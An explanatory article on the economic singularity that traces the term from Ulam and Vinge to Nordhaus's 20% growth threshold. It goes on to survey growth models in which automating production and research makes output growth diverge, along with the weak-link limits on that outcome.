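# The economic singularity: automation and diverging growth

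## What is an economic singularity, and where did the idea come from?

An economic singularity is a hypothetical period in which economic growth keeps speeding up instead of settling at a steady rate, because machines take over the work people now do to make goods and find new ideas. In some versions, output grows faster every year but is finite at every date, while in others the equations have output becoming infinite on a particular date. The subject belongs to growth economics, which studies why living standards rise over decades and centuries, but the word "singularity" came from mathematics.

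Such a regime would break with a steady record. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) points out that US income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years. At that pace, income doubles about every 35 years and has risen nearly twentyfold over the whole period. At 20% a year, it would double in less than four years.

### The history of the term

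In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in a 1958 memorial article for his friend John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing. *John von Neumann* recalls a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster, as if history were heading for "some essential singularity" after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave the idea one sentence in a long article, and in it he mentioned neither thinking machines nor economic output.

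The British mathematician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before 2000.

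Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both computer science and economics, took a much calmer view of automation in the same year. He expected computers to be able to do anything a person can do, but foresaw only a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated" rise in productivity. The economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, doubts that both predictions can be right, because productivity would probably accelerate a great deal if computers could do everything people do.

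Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity". His own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine as his first published statement of the idea. In a better-known talk for a NASA symposium ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw the singularity mainly as a limit on foresight, "a point where our models must be discarded". The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the idea to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which put the date at about 2045. Kurzweil seldom gave figures for the economy, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes his claim that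 US output could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year, which is modest beside his other forecasts.

Nordhaus turned this idea into a claim that economists could test, in a paper he first circulated in 2015 and later published in a journal (Nordhaus, 2021). He argued that fast progress in computing need not affect growth, because "the economy does not run on bits alone". Producing almost anything also takes labor, energy and materials, so the effect on growth depends on whether information can replace those inputs. He therefore left superhuman intelligence out of the definition and defined a singularity as the time when economic growth crosses 20% a year. He did not derive this threshold from theory, but anyone can use national accounts to check whether growth has crossed it.

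### Type I and Type II explosions

A growth rate of 20% could lead to very different outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones that has become a standard reference, distinguishes two cases. In a Type I growth explosion, growth rates rise without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

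Suppose growth starts at 2% and the growth rate doubles every 30 years. It passes 20% after about a century and 40% after 130 years, and it never stops rising, but output is still finite in every future year. This is a Type I explosion. Nordhaus's model also produces one, although he calls it a singularity.

Writers who give a date for the singularity often don't make clear which type they mean. Aghion and colleagues read Vinge as predicting a Type II event and Kurzweil as predicting a Type I event, with the new regime starting in 2045. They are right to hedge both readings. Vinge described smarter machines creating still smarter ones "on a still-shorter time scale", which is how a Type II explosion works. But he also called the process an "exponential runaway", and to an economist exponential growth is ordinary growth at a steady rate, such as 2% a year.

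### How economists describe growth

Growth models begin with a production function, an equation that gives output for any combination of inputs. A common one is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labor and A is the level of technology. If α is one third, a 3% increase in capital adds 1% to output. In a competitive economy α also equals the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital and not to workers.

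Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labor. If output and capital each grow by 3% in a year and labor grows by 1%, then with α at one third, capital accounts for one percentage point of output growth and labor for two thirds of a point. The other 1.3 points are TFP growth. Economists usually treat it as a measure of technological progress, though it also includes any errors in measuring output, capital and labor.

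The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily capital can replace labor. It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labor when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. In the equation above, σ equals 1, so the capital share stays the same however much capital the economy accumulates. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so as machines multiply, their owners collect a growing share of income and scarce labor matters less. When σ is below 1, each input is essential, so a haulage firm with ten drivers gains almost nothing from its hundredth truck. The share of income that goes to the plentiful input then falls. The same measure applies to tasks, and to goods that consumers might swap for one another.

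Ideas differ from both capital and labor because they are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Every factory in the world can use the same truck design at once, whereas a truck can have only one driver at a time. Kremer (1993), following Kenneth Arrow and Paul Romer, notes in *Population Growth and Technological Change* that the cost of inventing a technology does not depend on how many people use it. This leads to increasing returns. Doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output if the designs stay the same, and more than doubles it if the designs also improve.

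New ideas have a production function of their own. In a simple version, the amount of technology added each year is

dA/dt = c · R · A^φ

where R is research effort, c is a constant and φ expresses how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is 1, a research workforce of fixed size raises technology by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the same workforce delivers a smaller percentage gain each year, which is what economists mean when they say that ideas are getting harder to find.

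Charles Jones argued in the 1990s that φ must be below 1. In Kremer's retelling, φ = 1 would make the growth rate of technology proportional to population, but TFP growth stayed flat or fell after the Second World War while population rose. With φ below 1, technology can grow steadily only if research effort keeps growing too. Its long-run growth rate is n/(1−φ), where n is the growth rate of research effort. If effort grows by 1% a year and φ is 0.5, technology grows by 2% a year. On this account, America's steady 2% growth would fade if the research workforce stopped expanding.

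### A worked example

Now let machines do the research, and let the economy spend a fixed share of its output on them. If output is proportional to technology, research effort is too, and R in the equation above becomes a multiple of A. That adds one to the exponent. With a starting level of A = 1 and a starting growth rate of 2%,

dA/dt = 0.02 · A^(1+φ)

Aghion and colleagues use an equation of this form to explain the intuition behind their larger model. When φ is not zero, the solution is A = (1 − 0.02·φ·t)^(−1/φ), where t is the number of years. The table shows technology and its growth rate over time for three values of φ.

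| Year | φ = −0.5 | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0, growing 2.0% | 1.0, growing 2% | 1, growing 2% |
| 50 | 2.3, growing 1.3% | 2.7, growing 2% | 4, growing 4% |
| 90 | 3.6, growing 1.1% | 6.0, growing 2% | 100, growing 20% |
| 99 | 4.0, growing 1.0% | 7.2, growing 2% | 10,000, growing 200% |
| 100 | 4.0, growing 1.0% | 7.4, growing 2% | infinite |

With φ = 0, growth stays at 2% for ever. With φ = 0.5, the result is a Type II explosion. Growth takes 50 years to rise from 2% to 4%, crosses Nordhaus's line in year 90, and becomes infinite in year 100. The same equation holds throughout, so nothing special happens to the economy in year 90. The date of the explosion is 1/(0.02·φ), which makes it very sensitive to φ. It comes after 50 years if φ = 1 and after 500 if φ = 0.1. No real economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the equation has to fail before that date,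 and the practical question is how high growth gets first.

Even in the column where growth explodes, ideas get harder to find because φ is below 1, so each unit of research yields a shrinking percentage gain. The number of machines grows fast enough to make up for this. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth would accelerate only if φ were above 1, but any φ above zero is enough once output buys the researchers.

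### The population feedback and its end

Economies have long produced their own researchers. For most of history those researchers were people, and economies produced more of them by growing more food.

Three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois found the mathematical trace of this in 1960. Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded, because its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, proposed the opposite for a species that can communicate: larger numbers can form better coalitions against nature, so the growth rate rises with population. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve, which came out as

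N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The typical error was about 7%. The curve reaches infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years, and the article's full title gives the date as Friday, 13 November. The engineers wrote that people would not starve, because technology had always kept up, but would be "squeezed to death". The curve is close to the φ = 1 case in the worked example, with population in place of technology.

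Kremer takes the date as a joke, which it presumably was, but he takes the curve seriously and gives an economic reason for it, which the engineers had not done. His simplest model makes two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something whatever the size of the population, so twice as many people make technology grow twice as fast. The second is that, until recently, better technology did not make people richer for long, because the population grew until income per person fell back towards subsistence, as Thomas Malthus had argued. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of the population proportional to its size.

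The record fits surprisingly well. In the figures Kremer compiled, the population grew by 0.0003% a year a million years ago, when there were about 125,000 early humans, by 0.3% a year in 1700, when there were about 610 million people, and by 2% a year in the 1960s, when there were three billion. The fit alone is weak evidence, because two series that both rise for millennia tend to correlate whatever the cause, and the oldest figures rest on archaeology. But Kremer found much the same relationship using only the period after 200 BC. He also found stronger evidence by comparing societies that had no technological contact with one another. Technology changed faster in those that started with more land and so more people.

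A rival explanation is that technology speeds up by itself, regardless of population size. This would match the population record only if φ were about 4. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the war, so with φ at 4 its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but no such rise occurred. Kremer estimates φ at 2/5, which is on the explosive side of the line in the worked example. He inferred this from broad growth rates and an assumed share for land, rather than measuring it in a laboratory or industry.

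The loop broke because people in richer societies began to have fewer children. At low incomes, more income means more surviving children. At higher incomes, parents' time becomes more valuable and education matters more, so fertility falls. Kremer included this in the full version of his model, where technology eventually outpaces population growth, income per person rises, and population growth declines past a certain income. In his figures, world population growth peaked at 2.0% a year in the 1960s and had slipped to 1.8% by the 1980s. Even so, Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that world population was still ahead of the engineers' curve in 1994. By 2020 the formula predicted almost 27 billion people, but the world had fewer than 8 billion.

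In *1960*, an essay on the engineers' curve, Scott Alexander (2019) describes the slowdown in population growth as the cancellation of a singularity, and suggests that AI could revive it by turning money into researchers. A rich society may choose to have few children, but it can still build as many machines as its savings will pay for, without the twenty years it takes to raise a worker. If those machines can do research, automation would restore the feedback in which more output means more researchers and more ideas, which in turn raise output. The increasing returns from nonrival ideas then apply to what Aghion and colleagues call "accumulable factors", inputs that an economy can make more of by investing.

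## Under what conditions would automation make growth diverge?

### Better machines that build more machines

Growth can keep accelerating even if machines never do any research. Nordhaus shows how in a model with one product and two inputs. The first input is information capital (computers, software and related equipment), which improves at a constant rate set outside the model. The economy saves a fixed share of its output to build more of it. The second input is labor, which covers everything else and is fixed or grows slowly. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between the two inputs.

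If σ is below 1, labor is the bottleneck, and growth in output per person falls toward zero no matter how fast computers improve. If σ is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate. That rate is 5% if the capital share is one third, the workforce is fixed and computers improve by 10% a year.

If σ is above 1, production depends less and less on labor. The capital share tends to 1, and output becomes proportional to A·K, where A is now the efficiency of capital. Ignoring depreciation, the growth rate of output is then

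growth = h + s·A

where h is the yearly improvement in information capital and s is the share of output saved. Since A grows exponentially, so does the second term, and growth never stops rising. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If that number keeps rising, the stock of machines might double in one year and triple in the next. The result is a Type I explosion.

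Nordhaus ran a simulation to check that the result was not a mistake and would not take millennia to appear. He held labor constant, let information capital improve by 10% a year and set σ at 1.25, slightly above the borderline. After about 70 years, growth exceeded 200% a year, the top of his chart. Slower improvement in capital produces the same pattern, but much later.

In this simulation, wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80, even though labor's share of income shrinks towards zero. With σ at 1.25, every tenfold rise in output raises wages about sixfold and cuts labor's share by 37%. Wages rise because machines are imperfect substitutes for people, so having more machines makes human labor more valuable. Trammell and Korinek point out that this gain disappears if machines are perfect substitutes.

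If consumers spent ever more of their money on information goods, overall growth would rise only as far as that sector's growth rate, so a change in what people buy could not make growth diverge.

### Automating every task

Aghion and colleagues start from a less favorable assumption. They divide production into tasks and set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below 1, so that every task is essential. Once a task is automated, however, machines can completely replace workers in it. Scarce labor limits output as long as people do some of the tasks, so growth diverges only when machines do all of them.

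In their first example, machines take over every task in making goods, while technology keeps improving at a steady rate g. Output is again A·K, and growth is g + s·A before depreciation. Suppose technology improves by 2% a year and investment initially adds five percentage points to growth. Growth then starts at 7% and reaches 12% after 35 years, 22% after 70 and 42% after 105. This is a Type I explosion, the same result as Nordhaus's, but it comes from automating the last task instead of from having σ above 1.

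*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) offers a reason why the economy might get that far. In its model, production generates data as a by-product, and the data both improve machines at the tasks they already do and let them take on new ones. If the economy can also accumulate capital, growth explodes in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements and extra data bring steeply diminishing returns. Wages stagnate in the long run, unlike in Nordhaus's simulation. The last stretch of automation may be slow, however. With a fixed stock of capital, each halving of the share of tasks people do takes longer than the one before.

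The second example of Aghion and colleagues leaves people making the goods and gives all the research to machines. Output is A·L, the economy turns a share of it into machines, and the machines find ideas:

dA/dt = K · A^φ

If φ is above zero, this is a Type II explosion. To see why, suppose the constants are 1 and there is no depreciation. Technology then grows at the rate K·A^(φ−1) and capital at the rate A/K, and the product of these rates is A^φ. Technology must eventually grow faster than capital. If they grew at the same rate, K/A would be constant, so capital's growth rate would be constant while technology's kept rising, which is a contradiction. The square of technology's growth rate therefore eventually exceeds A^φ, so the growth rate itself exceeds A^(φ/2). That is the runaway equation from the earlier worked example, with φ/2 in place of φ.

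Kremer's estimate of φ, 2/5, would satisfy the condition. But Trammell and Korinek use a more recent estimate, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, that implies a φ of about −2 for the economy as a whole. At that value, automating research alone cannot make growth explode. It would only raise the long-run growth rate from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

Growth could still surge for a time along the way. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This capacity has been doubling about every ten months. A surge of that size might speed the arrival of machines that can also make goods, and automation would then soon spread beyond research.

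### Automating some of the tasks

In most forecasts, machines do part of the research and people do the rest. If σ between research tasks is below 1, the effect on long-run growth depends on whether automation continues. After a single wave of automation, machines accumulate in the automated tasks until extra ones add almost nothing, and the number of human researchers determines the pace of research. Those researchers can concentrate on fewer tasks, which works like a one-time increase in their number. The level of technology is permanently higher than it would have been, but its long-run growth rate does not change.

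If automation continues, researchers concentrate on fewer tasks each year. Suppose machines take over 0.5% of the remaining human tasks each year and σ is 0.5. Effective research effort then grows by 1% a year with no new researchers, which is enough for steady 2% growth in technology if φ is 0.5. Continuing automation can therefore raise the growth rate, or make up for a research workforce that has stopped growing, but it doesn't make growth accelerate without limit. If σ were above 1, growth would explode under fairly general conditions, even with no further automation, because researchers would no longer be essential. Aghion and colleagues regard this as a reason to treat σ below 1 as the natural case.

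Their third example sits on the borderline, with σ equal to 1. Here growth can explode while people still do many of the tasks. The two equations are

Y = A^η · K^α · L^(1−α)

dA/dt = c · K^b · A^φ

In this version α is the share of goods tasks that machines do, b is their share of research tasks, and η is the percentage by which output rises when technology improves by 1%. The numbers of workers and researchers are constant. A Type II explosion follows if

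[η/(1−α)] · [b/(1−φ)] > 1

The two brackets describe a feedback loop between technology and capital. Better technology raises output, which pays for more capital, and the first bracket is the percentage by which capital eventually rises for each 1% improvement in technology. More capital means more research, and the second bracket is the percentage by which technology eventually improves for each 1% rise in capital. If the product of the two brackets is above 1, the gains grow with each round of the loop, and if it is below 1, they shrink towards zero.

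If α, b and φ are all one half, the first bracket is 2η and the second is 1. Growth then explodes if η exceeds 1/2, even though people still do half of the tasks in both goods and research. The condition is much harder to meet if φ is −2. Even with η at 1 and machines doing every research task, growth would explode only if machines also did more than two thirds of the goods tasks.

The printed proof of this result has a faulty last step, but the condition stands. According to Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, the economist Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. Jones suspected there was a simpler argument, and in December 2025 he gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which found one. The argument replaces K with k = K^(1−α) and A with a = A^(1−φ), which removes the diminishing returns from each equation. Leaving out depreciation, k then increases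 at a rate that depends only on a, raised to the power η/(1−φ), and a increases at a rate that depends only on k, raised to the power b/(1−α). The product of those two powers is the left side of the condition. When it is above 1, a eventually increases at least as fast as a constant times itself raised to a power above 1, so it reaches infinity at a finite date.

The fourth example is closer to what Good and Vinge had in mind, because an AI improves itself first and the economy changes afterwards. Aghion and colleagues divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones and apply the runaway equation only to the cognitive ones, so the productivity of thinking becomes infinite at a finite date. Output may still stay finite, because physical tasks are surely essential to production, and unlimited thinking does little directly for a factory that is short of steel or trucks. Output diverges too only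 if the superintelligence speeds up invention in physical tasks. In the simplest equation for this, any positive effect of cognitive productivity on physical invention is enough, though Aghion and colleagues say there are reasons to doubt that equation.

### Feedback between software, chips and output

All four examples leave out a feature of AI that changes the arithmetic. Ideas get harder to find much faster in some fields than in others, and they have done so slowly in the fields that make AI cheaper. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, therefore split technology into software, computer hardware and everything else. Growth explodes in their model if

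f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/[(1−α)·β_A] > 1

Each f is the share of human tasks that AI has taken over: f_Y in producing output, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in general research. From here on, α is capital's share of income. Each β is the percentage by which research input must grow for technology in that field to improve by 1%, so a high β means ideas quickly get harder to find.

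The terms come from tracing the effects of a 1% rise in the amount of work AI can do. That amount depends on how efficient the software is, how much computing a dollar buys, and how many dollars the economy spends on it. The extra AI work raises research input in software by f_S percent, which improves software by f_S/β_S percent. Hardware improves by f_H/β_H percent in the same way. Output rises by f_Y percent because AI does some of the work, and by a further f_A/[(1−α)·β_A] percent because general technology improves. Higher output pays for more chips. If the four effects add up to more than 1%, they raise AI work by more than the original increase, and each round of the loop produces a larger increase than the last.

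The paper sets β_S at about 1, β_H at 0.2 and β_A at 3.1. With a capital share of about one third, automating tasks therefore has a weight of 1 in output, 1 in software research, 5 in hardware research and 0.48 in general research. Dividing 1 by the sum of the relevant weights gives the share of tasks that AI must take over for growth to diverge.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Sum of weights | Share needed for an explosion |
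|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.48 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100% |
| General research only | 0.48 | impossible |

These thresholds are surprisingly low because of hardware. According to Trammell and Korinek, the hardware figure comes from the fact that the efficiency of chips has grown five times as fast as the workforce that improves them. But this ratio measures the returns to chip research only if advances in other industries don't contribute to progress in chips. If the true value of β_H were 1, the threshold for automation everywhere would more than double, to 29%.

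*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, finds that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to diverge. Growth would pick up before then, since in their model automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the long-run growth rate. The thresholds also rest on the borderline assumption that σ between tasks is 1, which rules out weak links. The paper finds that sufficiently fast automation can still produce an explosion when there are weak links.

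Their best-known result is a simulation that reaches a singularity within six years. It uses recent trends in AI progress and assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. Software contributes 1 to the total in the condition and the other sectors together contribute about 0.32, which makes 1.32. They call this an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it also leaves out weak links.

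### How uncertain is the return to software research?

The six-year result depends heavily on β_S. If β_S is 1, fully automating software research brings the economy exactly to the threshold, and a little automation elsewhere pushes it past. If β_S were 1.5, software would contribute only 0.67, the total would be 0.99, just below the threshold, and growth would not explode. The 13% threshold hardly depends on β_S, because hardware contributes most of the total in that case.

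Existing estimates of β_S fall on both sides of 1. Trammell and Korinek cite a review which found that the computing needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than this gain in efficiency. This would put β_S just below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They span a wide range that includes 1, and the paper warns that the data on both research effort and software progress are poor.

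Research may not have produced most of the measured progress in software efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, better training data may account for most of it, and much of the measured gain may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scale. If so, comparing software efficiency with the number of researchers is a poor way to predict what many more researchers would achieve.

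Even a precise figure for β_S would combine two separate effects. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses one parameter for how much harder ideas become to find as software improves, and another for how much additional simultaneous effort speeds up progress. Past growth rates determine only the ratio of the two. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the second effect has a ceiling, which standard models leave out. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement in turn.

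Better tools can raise that ceiling, and in Trammell's model the outcome depends on how quickly they do. If the ability to divide up research improves as fast as the supply of machine researchers, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth explodes later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate for ever. Trammell suggests measuring this by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when the extra agents start to duplicate one another's work.

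Software research also uses computing power to run experiments. If the number of AI researchers grows while the supply of chips stays fixed, progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that an explosion in AI research requires both an elasticity of substitution (σ) above 1 between computing power and research labor and AI that improves itself faster than ideas get harder to find.

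## What could stop or slow the divergence?

### Four objections

Aghion, Jones and Jones raise four objections to their own examples of growth explosions. The simplest is that machines may never learn to do some essential tasks, in which case scarce human labor would keep limiting output.

Machines might also run short of ideas. Aghion and colleagues consider two reasons why research gets harder. The first is the burden of knowledge, which means that each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can add anything. This may matter less to an AI, which could absorb far more of existing knowledge. The second is that researchers find the easy ideas first, much as anglers fish out a pond. AI might not help with this, since a better angler "would not change what is in the pond". This second effect could make φ negative, which makes an explosion harder to reach but, as with the earlier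 estimate of −2, doesn't rule one out.

The laws of physics may limit how much some essential processes can improve, even after full automation. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly, because Carnot's theorem limits the share of heat that an engine can turn into useful work. When σ is below 1, the processes hardest to improve end up determining output. However, an economy can still generate more power by building more plants. Aghion and colleagues accept that if machines can do all the remaining tasks cheaply, the economy could keep growing by building more of everything, and growth could accelerate if those tasks improve even somewhat.

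Their last objection is that AI could remove the incentive for people to do research. A new product earns money only until a better one replaces it. In their model, each innovation has a first step that machines can do and a second that requires people. If AI makes the first step so fast that innovations follow one another without a pause, human research earns nothing, people stop doing it and growth tapers off. The argument holds only if people remain necessary for the second step and are paid out of private profit.

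### Infinitely many improvements

A Type II explosion also requires infinitely many improvements in a finite time, because each improvement multiplies output by only a finite amount. In the earlier worked example with φ at 0.5, technology takes 29 years to double for the first time, about two weeks for the 20th and 21 minutes for the 40th. But designing, building and testing something new always takes some time. If each round of improvement has a minimum duration, however short, infinitely many rounds take forever and output never becomes infinite.

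Very fast growth would still be possible. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Even a Type I explosion could happen if each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last.

### What infinite productivity would be worth

Of all these obstacles, economists have studied the essential tasks most closely. They call them weak links, because such tasks limit total output however productive the other tasks become. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much weak links matter by taking an extreme case. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

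(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Automated tasks no longer limit output, so output depends on the tasks that remain. The lower the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), the less the economy gains from an abundance of one thing. Software accounts for about 2% of US output and labor receives about two thirds. Jones and Tonetti assume that half of labor's share pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer.

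| σ | Infinite software (s = 2%) | Infinite cognitive labor (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | × 1.007 | × 1.14 |
| 0.3 | × 1.009 | × 1.19 |
| 0.5 | × 1.02 | × 1.50 |
| 0.75 | × 1.06 | × 3.4 |
| 0.9 | × 1.20 | × 38 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, so unlimited thinking at no cost would make the economy only 19% larger (they report 18%, but the formula gives 19%). Even infinite productivity in 95% of tasks would multiply output by only 3.6.

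They have two reasons for choosing such a low value. First, most of the estimates they cite for substitution between capital and labor lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and σ between tasks should be lower still, because firms can also respond to expensive labor by automating more tasks. Second, the share of income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. This is the Baumol effect, in which fast-improving sectors take a shrinking share of spending and slow ones a growing share.

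However, the evidence doesn't establish 0.3 as the right value. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* and note that estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Charles Jones is an author of both papers. Using 0.5 instead of 0.3 raises the gain from infinite cognitive labor from 19% to 50%.

The 19% figure also depends on every displaced worker staying idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same production function would give a gain of about 48%, even with no new capital. A one-time gain can still mean fast growth for a while. Spread over ten years, 48% adds about 4% a year, and spread over four, more than 10% a year.

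### Seventy years of automation

To find out how quickly weak links disappear, Jones and Tonetti needed to know when machines took over each task in the past. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but decided it would take too long and used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. For each industry, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed in 1950. It then estimated, at ten-year intervals, how far firms had automated each one.

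By this count, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. When σ is 0.3, concentrating workers on 1.7% fewer tasks raises the productivity of labor by about 2.4%. That is slightly more than the 2.3% yearly growth that Jones and Tonetti measure, so people getting better at the tasks they still do explains none of it. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. In the computer industry the gap was 9.5 points.

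Automation raised productivity mainly by moving work from people to machines, which improve faster. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated nothing more after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's dates. If automation went half as fast as those dates imply, the estimated gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti, who call the measurement "heroic", report this check and plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

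### Two simulated futures

They then use the same numbers to simulate the future. In the simulation, the economy spends a fixed share of output on research, new ideas improve machines much faster than people, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Ideas get harder to find, with φ at −2.

If AI continues the past pattern of private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady 2% growth. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no visible difference whether machines eventually do everything or 3% of tasks always need people.

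In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If they do, growth eventually drops to about the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Even with machines improving at that speed, the process takes about 40 years. That length is more useful than the dates, which need some caution because the simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the rate in the other one, and an economy that began the process later would reach each stage later.

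These numbers come from a March 2026 draft. In a talk that May, Jones showed higher growth in the fast case, reaching 7.3% by 2030 and 13% by 2040, while the slow case had barely changed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, also gives the 13% figure and puts σ at 0.2.

### When automation outruns weak links

The slow simulation is closer to an explosion than it looks. When the share of human tasks keeps shrinking but never quite reaches zero, the condition for growth to explode in Jones and Tonetti's model is roughly

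(yearly improvement of people) + x/(1−σ) > initial growth of output

where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With people improving by 0.5% a year, σ at 0.3 and output growing by 3% (2% per person plus 1% population growth), x has to exceed about 1.75%. The historical figure is 1.7%. Just below the line, growth doesn't explode but heads for 19% a year in the very long run, so slowly that it has reached only 2.5% by 2075. The computer industry's rate of about 4% is far above the line. ChatGPT's dates are much too rough to show which side of 1.75% the whole economy is on.

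This fits the finding by Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors that fast enough automation overcomes weak links. If better technology lets machines take over the remaining tasks faster each year, growth can accelerate without limit even though σ is below 1.

The disagreement is largely about the speed of automation. In his essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey illustrates it with an earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti. He attributes most of the gap between the two camps to economists treating weak links as serious constraints. By his account, their papers suggest that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion might become detectable only after 2100.

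The blogger behind Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones and Tonetti's model but disputes its inputs. Jones and Tonetti extend a trend in which automation removes a small share of the remaining human tasks each year, leaving a long tail of tasks that people do for decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom or rewiring a renovated building. He argues that machines which can learn almost any task break that trend, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 would be too early to show the break. He expects robots to match typical workers by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, with the remaining weak links being things like energy supply instead of human labor.

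This is a fair objection to using the past as a guide, but the robots are also a forecast. They must be cheap and numerous as well as capable before they replace workers across the economy. Jones argues that growth will not accelerate until machines have removed the vast majority of weak links.

In other models, growth can rise sharply with much less automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations in which growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, although growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50% to 70% of them. The simulations include bottlenecks between tasks, and the results depend on how strong those bottlenecks are.

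### Can a million researchers work at once?

Even if machines do all the research, they may duplicate one another's work. Doubling every input to a factory at least doubles its output, because the factory can do the same thing twice, but a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. Trammell therefore adds to the standard models a limit on how many researchers can do useful work at the same time.

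AI research has at least two such limits. First, some computations in training a model must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. Second, a million AI researchers have to divide up the work, avoid repeating it and learn from one another's results. Machines may be much better at this than people, since copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records instantly. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump, after which the ceiling would have to keep rising.

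The earlier worked example, which sets φ at 0.5 and has the number of machine researchers grow in step with technology, helps show why his three cases matter.

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, nothing changes and the explosion comes in year 100.
- If it rises three quarters as fast, the explosion comes in year 200.
- If it rises half as fast, growth stays at 2% a year for ever.

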